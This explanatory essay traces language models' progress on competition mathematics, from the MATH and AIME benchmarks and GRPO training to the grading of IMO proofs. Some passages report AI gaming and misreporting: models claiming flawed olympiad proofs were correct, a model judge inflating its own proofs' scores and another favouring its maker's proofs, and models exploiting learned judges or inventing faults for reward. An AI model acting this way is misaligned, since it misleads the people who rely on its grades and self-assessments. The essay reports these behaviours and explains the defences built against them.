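The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder than most of MATH, which includes older AIME problems at its top difficulty level. Students qualify through an earlier contest and have three hours to solve 15 problems without a calculator. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The median student solves four to six problems, according to *AIME* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Each year's two versions of the exam give researchers 30 new problems.

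The best of the first models tested on MATH, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, scored 6.9%. GPT-3, more than 100 times larger, scored 5.2% after seeing a few solved examples. These early models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, while later models do better. Six university students who had an hour for 20 of the problems solved between 40% and 90%.

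Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if accuracy kept rising with size at the same slow rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, compared with GPT-3's roughly 10¹¹. They concluded that larger models would not be enough and that progress would probably require new methods.

### The 2021 forecasts and Minerva

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind MATH, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the record score for each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that they expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and more than 50% by 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high.

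On June 30, 2022, the day the first forecast fell due, Google published a score of 50.3% for a model called Minerva. The previous record was about 7%, lower than the forecasters had predicted for that date. Minerva's score was about what they had expected for 2025.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of Google's general language model PaLM that was trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, with the formulas kept intact. Minerva wrote out its solutions and had no calculator. The additional training raised the largest model's score on the MATH problems from 8.8% to 33.6%.

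The rest of the gain came from voting. Minerva attempted each problem 64 times, and a program took the most common answer. This works because wrong answers usually vary, so they rarely outnumber the right one. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer in more than 10%, the vote will nearly always pick the right answer. The forecasting contest allowed voting, but Minerva's score without it, 33.6%, is the fair comparison with another model's single attempts, and was still more than two and a half times the forecast.

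Hendrycks and colleagues were right that increasing model size alone would not solve MATH. PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still failed on more than 90% of the problems. They also expected that solving MATH would require new algorithms, but most of Minerva's improvement came from training on more mathematical text.

By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, again by majority vote. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) attributes it to OpenAI researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-4 on mathematics. That August, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, but the forecasting rules excluded tools. A commenter who had helped collect the human scores on MATH explained that tools were excluded because a short script can try all 1,000 possible answers on many AIME problems. With tools allowed, the test would measure whether a model can write the script rather than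 whether it can solve the problem.

### From 12% to 98% on the AIME

By September 2024 the leading models did so well on MATH that OpenAI no longer considered it useful for telling them apart. The company used the AIME instead when it launched its reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* gives these results for the 2024 exams:

| Model | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
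| GPT-4o | single attempt | 12% |
| o1 | single attempt | 74% |
| o1 | majority vote of 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1 | best of 1,000 attempts, picked by a trained scoring program | 93% |

Only the first two rows compare the models fairly. In a single attempt, GPT-4o solved about 2 of 15 problems and o1 about 11.

Vals AI tested later models in a uniform way. Each model attempted all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams eight times, with an instruction to reason step by step. The scores are averages over single attempts:

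| Model | Year of release | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | 2024 | 14.0% |
| o1 | 2024 | 71.5% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 83.7% |
| o3 | 2025 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 98.1% |

OpenAI's tool-assisted scores for o3 and o4-mini are not comparable with these. By April 2026, so many models were scoring close to perfect that Vals AI stopped running the test on new ones.

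In 2025 most of the remaining errors were on the hardest problems. The research group Epoch AI sorted that year's AIME problems by their position in the exam, since later problems are harder. Several models solved more than 95% of problems 1 to 13, but the best score on the last two was GPT-5's 69%. GPT-5 solved each of those at least once in four attempts, so it could solve them, but not reliably. There were two exams that year, so this result rests on only four problems.

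Longer reasoning accounts for part of the progress. Vals AI ran some models with their thinking mode on and off. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 78.2% with it on and 44.2% with it off, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.4% and 76.9%. The prompt asked for reasoning in both cases, so turning the mode off did not limit the models to giving only an answer. Opus 4.5 wrote about 1,300 tokens per problem with the mode off and 17,700 with it on. Its shorter solutions were still right more often than o1's, which averaged 11,000 tokens, so newer models also reason better per token.

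### Training on groups of answers

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. To decide how much each attempt counts, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a rule from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

The model writes a group of 16 attempts at each question. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, for example 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and an additional reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. The training program then compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the attempt's advantage:

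Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the marble problem, and two of them arrive at 7. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are then:

- for each of the two correct attempts, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
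- for each of the six wrong attempts, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update pushes the model strongly toward the two correct solutions and weakly away from the six wrong ones. If six attempts had been correct, each would have received +0.58, and each of the two wrong ones −1.73. The rarer outcome in a group always gets the larger weight. If all eight attempts also earned the layout reward, it would cancel out because it would raise each attempt's score and the average equally.

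Older methods estimated the expected reward with a second model, usually about as large as the first. Using the group average instead saves a lot of memory and computation.

The full formula also limits how much one update can change the model. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The training program maximizes the average over the group of

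min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a correct attempt's contribution to the total stops growing once the attempt is 1 + ε times as likely as before. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

If the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them about solving the problem, because no attempt is better than the average. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of the method that leaves out such groups. Training problems therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁶). At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is less than 2%.

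DeepSeek first applied the method to a base model without showing it any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. During 10,400 training updates of 32 questions each, its single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote of 16 attempts reached 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit directly. The score and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

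R1-Zero started from a base model trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could already solve some AIME problems, so R1-Zero's training had correct answers to reinforce.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Because the reward depends on the final answer, this training reinforces a faulty argument that reaches the right number as much as a sound one. Lewkowycz and colleagues read a mid-sized Minerva model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came with wrong or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level, the figure was 30%.

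A model is more likely to get credit for faulty reasoning if one correct answer in many attempts counts as success. The same version of Minerva found the right answer at least once in 256 attempts for 84.5% of the problems. After allowing for faulty reasoning, Lewkowycz and colleagues could say only that it had truly solved more than 68%.

An informed guess can work on the AIME, although a blind one almost never does. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that a model may find an answer by spotting a pattern or trying every case, without a mathematical argument. For example, it could work out the first few cases of a problem and extend the pattern without proving that it holds. Students can do this too, since the AIME does not ask for proofs.

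Minerva's error rates probably do not apply to the leading models of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% over eight runs, whereas luck would produce different answers on different attempts. A model this consistent must have a method that works on these problems, though its arguments may still have gaps. AIME scores are therefore strong evidence that models can find answers, but weaker evidence that they can justify them.

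DeepSeek decided against using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges during long training. Checking only the answer lets faulty arguments through, but models find it harder to exploit.

### Scores on newly held contests

AIME problems and their solutions appear online soon after each exam, so models may have seen them in training. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's results on the 2024 exam almost a year after students sat it. Some developers also train on old exams directly. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with the training problems for DAPO and found 53 in both. Removing the overlapping problems left only 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023. Training on past exams is a normal way to prepare for a new one, but a model's scores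 on exams it trained on don't show how well it solves new problems.

To avoid problems that models may have seen in training, Balunovic and colleagues test them on new contests, typically within hours or days of the event. They average the scores from four attempts per problem. To check for leaked problems, they compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using students' results to correct for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 exam than their 2025 scores would predict. For QwQ-Preview-32B, an Alibaba model, the gap was about 40 points. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a student-run contest that is less likely to be in training data.

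Leaks inflated many scores on the 2024 AIME, but they don't explain the overall rise. On the February 2025 HMMT, models released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, solved fewer than 10% of the problems. Scores rose sharply with o1 and kept rising with later reasoning models. GPT-5 solved 88.3% of the HMMT problems and 95.0% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 66.8% and 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants. GPT-5 came out after both contests, so its training could have included the problems. But Balunovic and colleagues had found in February 2025 that reasoning models that did well on older contests also did well on new ones.

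Even a new contest may contain familiar problems. Researchers found similar versions online of 8 problems from the 2025 AIME and one from HMMT. Most were easy, and the overlap had little effect on the results.

Contest problems that are hard enough have since run out. In 2025 the MathArena team collected Apex, a set of 12 short-answer problems that no leading model could solve (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). By 2026 the team had retired Apex and all its other competition tests because models did too well on them or might have seen the problems (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). It now takes short-answer questions from new research papers. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.4% of the October 2026 set correctly, with access to code but not to the internet.

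### Whether targeting caused the rise

The evidence that developers targeted a weakness is much stronger for competition mathematics than for letter counting or long multiplication. Google assembled a large mathematical training set for Minerva. DeepSeek built one for DeepSeekMath, with 120 billion tokens according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on solutions to MATH problems. DeepSeek wrote a program to reward correct answers and tracked R1-Zero's progress on the AIME. Both DeepSeek and OpenAI cited AIME scores when they presented their reasoning models to the public.

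The clearest evidence that this work caused the improvement comes from Minerva, because Google tested the same model with and without the mathematical training. The training raised its MATH score by 25 percentage points, but raised its score on multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics by only 5, from 58.7% to 63.9%. DeepSeek's results support the same conclusion. The company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because those tests take a long time to run, and it reported no large improvement over its previous model on those tasks.

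Anthropic's models also fit this pattern. The company said in early 2025 that it had put somewhat less effort into competition problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that Claude models have generally been worse at mathematics, and better at software engineering, than their overall ability would predict. The gap in mathematics was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which may mean that Anthropic's priorities changed or that general progress narrowed it.

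Training on mathematics and programming seems to have improved o1's reasoning on other tasks too, but on some by much less than on the AIME. Understanding AI found that o1 was far better than its rivals at everyday puzzles, such as whether 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters and whether a car full of helium would float away. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

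GPT-4o solved about one AIME problem in eight in 2024, and GPT-5 solved more than nine in ten a year later. OpenAI was already working on competition mathematics by the first half of 2023, so the change took a little over two years from then. On MATH, about two and a half years passed between Minerva and R1, which scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in January 2025. AIME fits the two-year convention reasonably well, and MATH slightly exceeds it. Both results hold only for models that can write out their reasoning.

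## Olympiad proofs

On the AIME, a model gets full credit for the right number even if its argument is wrong. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires complete proofs, which people read and mark. In March 2025, reasoning models that solved most AIME problems failed almost completely at another contest that required proofs. Sixteen months later, several systems had perfect scores on the IMO's problems.

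### How people mark a proof

The IMO is an annual contest for students under 20. More than 100 countries each send a team of up to six. On each of two days, students have 4.5 hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About a tenth of the students win gold, and the score they need depends on that year's problems. It was 29 in 2024 and 2026, and 35 in 2025.

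*IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025) describes how the IMO marks proofs. Chen was a coordinator, the IMO's term for a marker, in both years. Before any papers arrive, the coordinators for a problem solve it themselves and write a marking scheme, which sets the credit for each kind of partial progress. They then read the papers and settle each score in a meeting with the leader of the student's team.

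Even experts find it hard to write such a scheme. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, the coordinators worked out every optimal strategy in advance, so they knew what correct solutions would look like. Their wording for two one-point items was still long-winded. In 2025 they spent a lot of time arguing about a step that, as far as Chen remembers, no student took, and they failed to foresee several mistakes that students made.

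A program can check AIME answers against a key, but it cannot mark proofs that way, because many different arguments can be correct and a single wrong step can invalidate a long proof. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a student might conclude that it always does. All forty calculations would be right, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A marker has to notice that the student checked cases without proving the general claim.

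### Formal proofs and the silver medal of 2024

One way around this problem is to write proofs in a language that a computer can check, the best known of which is Lean. For example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even can be stated in Lean as "if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k." The proof supplies k = m + n, and Lean confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

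With Lean as the checker, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on proofs as well as on short answers. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with AlphaProof. A translator built on Google's Gemini model first turned about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, and training reinforced the attempts that Lean accepted. Even a mistranslated statement could be useful practice, since Lean could still check a proof of it. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test by generating many variants of the problem and practicing on them.

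In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems. They scored 28 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the contest's hardest problem.

The two systems had advantages over the students. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and that the computation took two to three days. The result was therefore good evidence that a specialized system could find hard proofs with a formal checker to guide it, but no evidence that a chatbot could write a proof that a person would accept.

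### Reasoning models on the 2025 US olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested that ability on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO and is about as hard. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, so the first models could not have seen them. Each model attempted all six problems four times. Four judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs, with two judges per problem, and in the first round they did not know which model had written each proof.

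Petrov and colleagues also asked whether a model could replace the judges. They gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. The table shows average scores out of 42 from the human judges and from one of these models, OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Model | Human judges | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
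| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The contest took place before the release of o3, o4-mini and the newer version of R1. Of the models available at the time, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 5%. The original R1 scored under 5%, although it had solved nearly all the short-answer problems in MATH-500 two months earlier.

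Unlike students, who usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, the models almost always claimed success. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 on Problem 2. The models' most common fault was bad logic, such as a step that did not follow. They also often assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, and o3-mini tended to skip essential steps by calling them trivial. Their algebra and arithmetic were mostly sound.

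Some mistakes came from training on short answers. Many models put a final answer in a box when the problem did not call for one. Alibaba's QwQ worked out that every even number met the condition in Problem 5, but then boxed only the number 2.

The models were just as unreliable at grading proofs. As the table shows, o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as human graders did. It also rated the original R1 slightly above the newer version, though human graders gave the newer one six times as many points. Of the other two judges, Claude 3.7 was also far too generous, while o4-mini came closer to the human scores but favored proofs by OpenAI's models. Using o3-mini's scores as a training reward would have taught a model to present flawed proofs as correct.

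Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". That was true of the models they tested, but two companies had much better ones four months later.

### Two gold-medal scores

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points at that year's IMO, the minimum for gold. The models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the company's model had no tools or internet access.

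Both models solved Problems 1 to 5 but missed Problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The minimum is 2,112. An obvious arrangement, which leaves one diagonal uncovered and fills the rest of each row with a strip on either side, takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles, because the first and last rows need only one strip each. No language model found the minimum or proved that fewer tiles would not be enough, though five students had perfect scores.

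Google had entered officially. According to Luong and Lockhart, IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. OpenAI had not entered, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former IMO medalists, not the IMO, marked its proofs. OpenAI said three of them marked each proof independently and then agreed on the score.

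Some of the people who marked the students' papers were unhappy with the arrangement. The volunteer grader sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from the full process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Coordinators who did so would have had no discussion with colleagues to keep their marks consistent. Neither writer names the company, so it is unclear how far these complaints apply to Google.

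Both companies published their proofs, which are better evidence than either company's grading because anyone can check them. Forum readers who worked through some of the proofs thought those would get full marks, although OpenAI's were oddly written and sometimes repetitive.

Nobody outside the companies could check how the models had produced the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing power or whether people had helped. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medalist, argued that such details matter a great deal, because students would do far better if all six members of a team worked on the same problem and their leader submitted only the best solution.

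The timing of the announcements was also disputed. The IMO had asked the companies it worked with to hold their results until July 28, according to The Express Tribune. OpenAI, which was not one of those companies, announced its score on July 19. According to sragavan99, the announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals and drew press coverage away from them. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the company had spoken to one IMO board member, who had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. Google got permission to publish early and did so on July 21. The committee of the programming olympiad, IOI (2025), discussed the "immense backlash" at the IMO that month as a warning for its own contest.

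### How hard the five problems were

The gold medals were weaker evidence of progress than the headlines suggested, because the 2025 problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses Chen's difficulty ratings, in which 50 means "brutal". Problems 1 to 5 have ratings between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 has a rating of 50. The year before, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models were better than AlphaProof at hard problems. Chen also found Problems 1 to 5 surprisingly accessible, and 45 students tied at 35 points.

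Epoch AI argued that the real progress was in reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. In March, the leading models had claimed to solve nearly every problem but had solved almost none. Wei reported that OpenAI's new model submitted no solution to Problem 6 because it "knew" it did not have a correct one. OpenAI is the only source for this, but it did not publish a proof for that problem, which is consistent with Wei's account.

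### What the companies disclosed

Google published an outline of its method. The model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had trained it further with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and had given it a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The company did not publish the collection or the hints, or say how many solutions the model explored or how much computing power it used.

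OpenAI published even less. Its researchers said that the model could think for hours and that new, general techniques had made it much better at tasks whose results are hard to check. They did not explain how training had rewarded a good proof, how many attempts the model made at each problem, or how it chose among them.

Both companies presented their models as general-purpose, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported, and OpenAI's researchers stressed that theirs was not built for the IMO. Such statements can mean that the model has no parts that work only on olympiad problems, as AlphaGeometry 2 does, or that the company uses the same training method for other tasks. They can also make the much stronger claim that the training included no special effort on olympiad problems, but the evidence is against this. Scientific American (2025) reports that a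 few months before the contest, a three-person team at OpenAI set out to use olympiad problems to train a model to write proofs. Brown also said that the company had collected high-quality mathematical data and trained on it. OpenAI's method may well be general, but both companies were targeting proofs, and Google wrote hints for this contest.

### Training a model to mark proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in much more detail that November. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to mark proofs, then used its marks as the reward for training another to write them.

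They started with 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The marking model, or verifier, learned by reinforcement to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

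1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if it invents the faults it lists. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier supplied these ratings, so they are weak evidence that the reports improved.

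The proof-writing model had the same habit that Petrov and colleagues had seen in others. When it reviewed its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the verifier easily found mistakes. The researchers responded by making it write a self-assessment after every proof and rewarding both. For an answer in the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. With m = 1, the possible rewards include:

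| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| fatally flawed (s = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| fatally flawed (s = 0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| correct (s = 1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| correct (s = 1) | 1 | 1.00 |

A model gets no reward for claiming that a flawed proof is correct, and a small reward for reporting that it is flawed. It gets the most reward if it finds and fixes the flaws before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and marking the proofs by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the marking by having the verifier examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. If no fault was confirmed, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, no human marked any proofs. In spot checks, the automated marks agreed well with experts' judgments.

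For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each of them 64 times. It then revised the best ones based on the faults it had found, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. DeepSeek's experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. Solutions to both contests were public by the time DeepSeek published these results, so the results are weaker evidence than a score from a live contest.

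### Repeated checking without new training

Some of the ability to write proofs was already present in models that anyone could use. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got five of the six IMO problems out of Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing only how they used it:

1. Gemini writes a solution, with instructions to put rigor first and to admit it if the solution is incomplete.
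2. It reviews and improves its draft. This gives it a fresh allowance of 32,768 thinking tokens, since the first draft nearly always uses up the original one.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as a strict grader and lists errors and gaps in the proof.
4. It can go over the list again and remove false alarms.
5. It revises the proof, and the checking starts again.
6. The program accepts the proof once it has passed the check five times.

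The same procedure also solved five problems with either xAI's Grok 4 or GPT-5. The MathArena team had earlier let each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its best one for human judges to mark. In that test, Gemini scored 31.6% of the points, Grok 4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Choosing the best of many attempts was therefore much less effective than finding and repairing faults.

Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified Huang and Yang's IMO result. An early version also included hints on two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction. But the MathArena team later ran the procedure on a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang released their code. Gemini scored 94.5% with the procedure and 57.7% without it. This is good evidence that the procedure works, and that the low scores of early 2025 were partly due to how people were using the models.

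Repeated checks help most when their mistakes are independent. If a checker misses a serious error 20% of the time, five independent checks will all miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But a checker that can't detect a certain kind of error will miss it every time.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that combined trained graders with repeated revision. At the 2026 IMO, the system made up to 384 attempts at each problem in the first round and accepted a proof only if the proof got full marks on all 16 checks. Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own checks and a separate panel of AI judges had both put the total at about 32, because both gave too much credit to the same two proofs.

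Nvidia published its models, training data and code, and reported how much computing power it used. Across both days, the system wrote about 2.3 billion tokens and used 4,800 hours of processor time, although the two sessions lasted only nine hours in total. The students' time limit therefore does little to restrict a system that can run on hundreds of processors at once.

### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters had expected an AI to take much longer to win gold. In July 2021, the median prediction on one public forecasting question was 2043. It moved to 2029 a year later, then to 2028, and was 2026 by July 2024. Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had predicted in 2021 that the best model would solve 30% of the MATH problems by July 2025, and had thought other people's forecasts were too optimistic.

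In February 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contest's time limits. The stake was one "bit" of credit for good judgment, matching the factor of two between their probabilities. Christiano wrote beforehand that losing would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, perhaps enough to raise the chance of transformational AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

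The two gold-medal scores came at the last contest the bet covered, and they favor Yudkowsky. However, Christiano had separately put the chance of an AI solving a contest's hardest problem below 4%, and no AI solved Problem 6.

### Perfect scores in 2026

GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores a year later, at the IMO in Shanghai: Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) for its model dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students got perfect scores. Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions to the IMO's organizers for marking within a set time, without human help. This procedure is much closer to a controlled test than the improvised marking of 2025.

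Other perfect scores came from outside the official process. The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for each of four systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but GMA Network does not say who marked them. A stricter test produced fewer perfect scores. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes five models' attempts at the problems, which came out after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both its maker's software and AutoFyn's. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of full marks in OpenAI's software and scored 2.0 points higher in AutoFyn's. Less advanced models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. If Das's OpenAI system was GPT-5.6 Sol, its perfect score may reflect variation between runs or more lenient marking.

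With formal proofs, the result doesn't depend on how strict a grader is. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 each solved formal versions of all six problems when they worked through repeated sessions of solving, reviewing and checking.

AI's weakness at writing olympiad proofs in ordinary language fits the definition of a quick collapse. OpenAI's team started work in early 2025, when the leading models were failing almost completely, and the first perfect scores came about a year and a half later. Google had begun work on formal proofs by 2024, and counting from then would make it two years or more. The collapse also depends on letting a system write at great length, often with many drafts and checks. But the developers achieved it largely without a simple program that could tell a good proof from a bad one.

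Models also began to solve problems that no mathematician had solved. In July 2025, Marcus wrote in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year was "pure fantasy". According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures and other open statements in January 2026. The next month, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four more on its own in a study of 700. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. On August 1, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model, Astra, on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with a Lean certificate for each. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent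 Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it had passed several independent checks by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

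## Weaknesses that were targeted and held out longer

Some weaknesses have lasted much longer than the one in olympiad proofs. They include multiplying long numbers without written steps and counting long rows of letters, though developers seem to have neglected the counting. Researchers have worked openly on two others, invented facts and image classifiers' mistakes with slightly altered pictures. It is less clear whether misreading clocks belongs in this group. The ARC-AGI puzzles looked resistant for years but no longer do.

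### Invented facts

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

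Developers had started targeting invented facts by 2022 at the latest. Kalai and colleagues, who are at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, cite studies from 2020 onward in which models invented fewer facts when they could look things up. They also cite work from 2022 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. This training reduced some false claims, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues wrote that even the latest models still hallucinated, "despite extensive work on the problem".

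They trace many of these errors to the first stage of training, on predicting text. A model can learn spelling from countless examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If the training text mentions a birthday only once, the model has little to learn it from. An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

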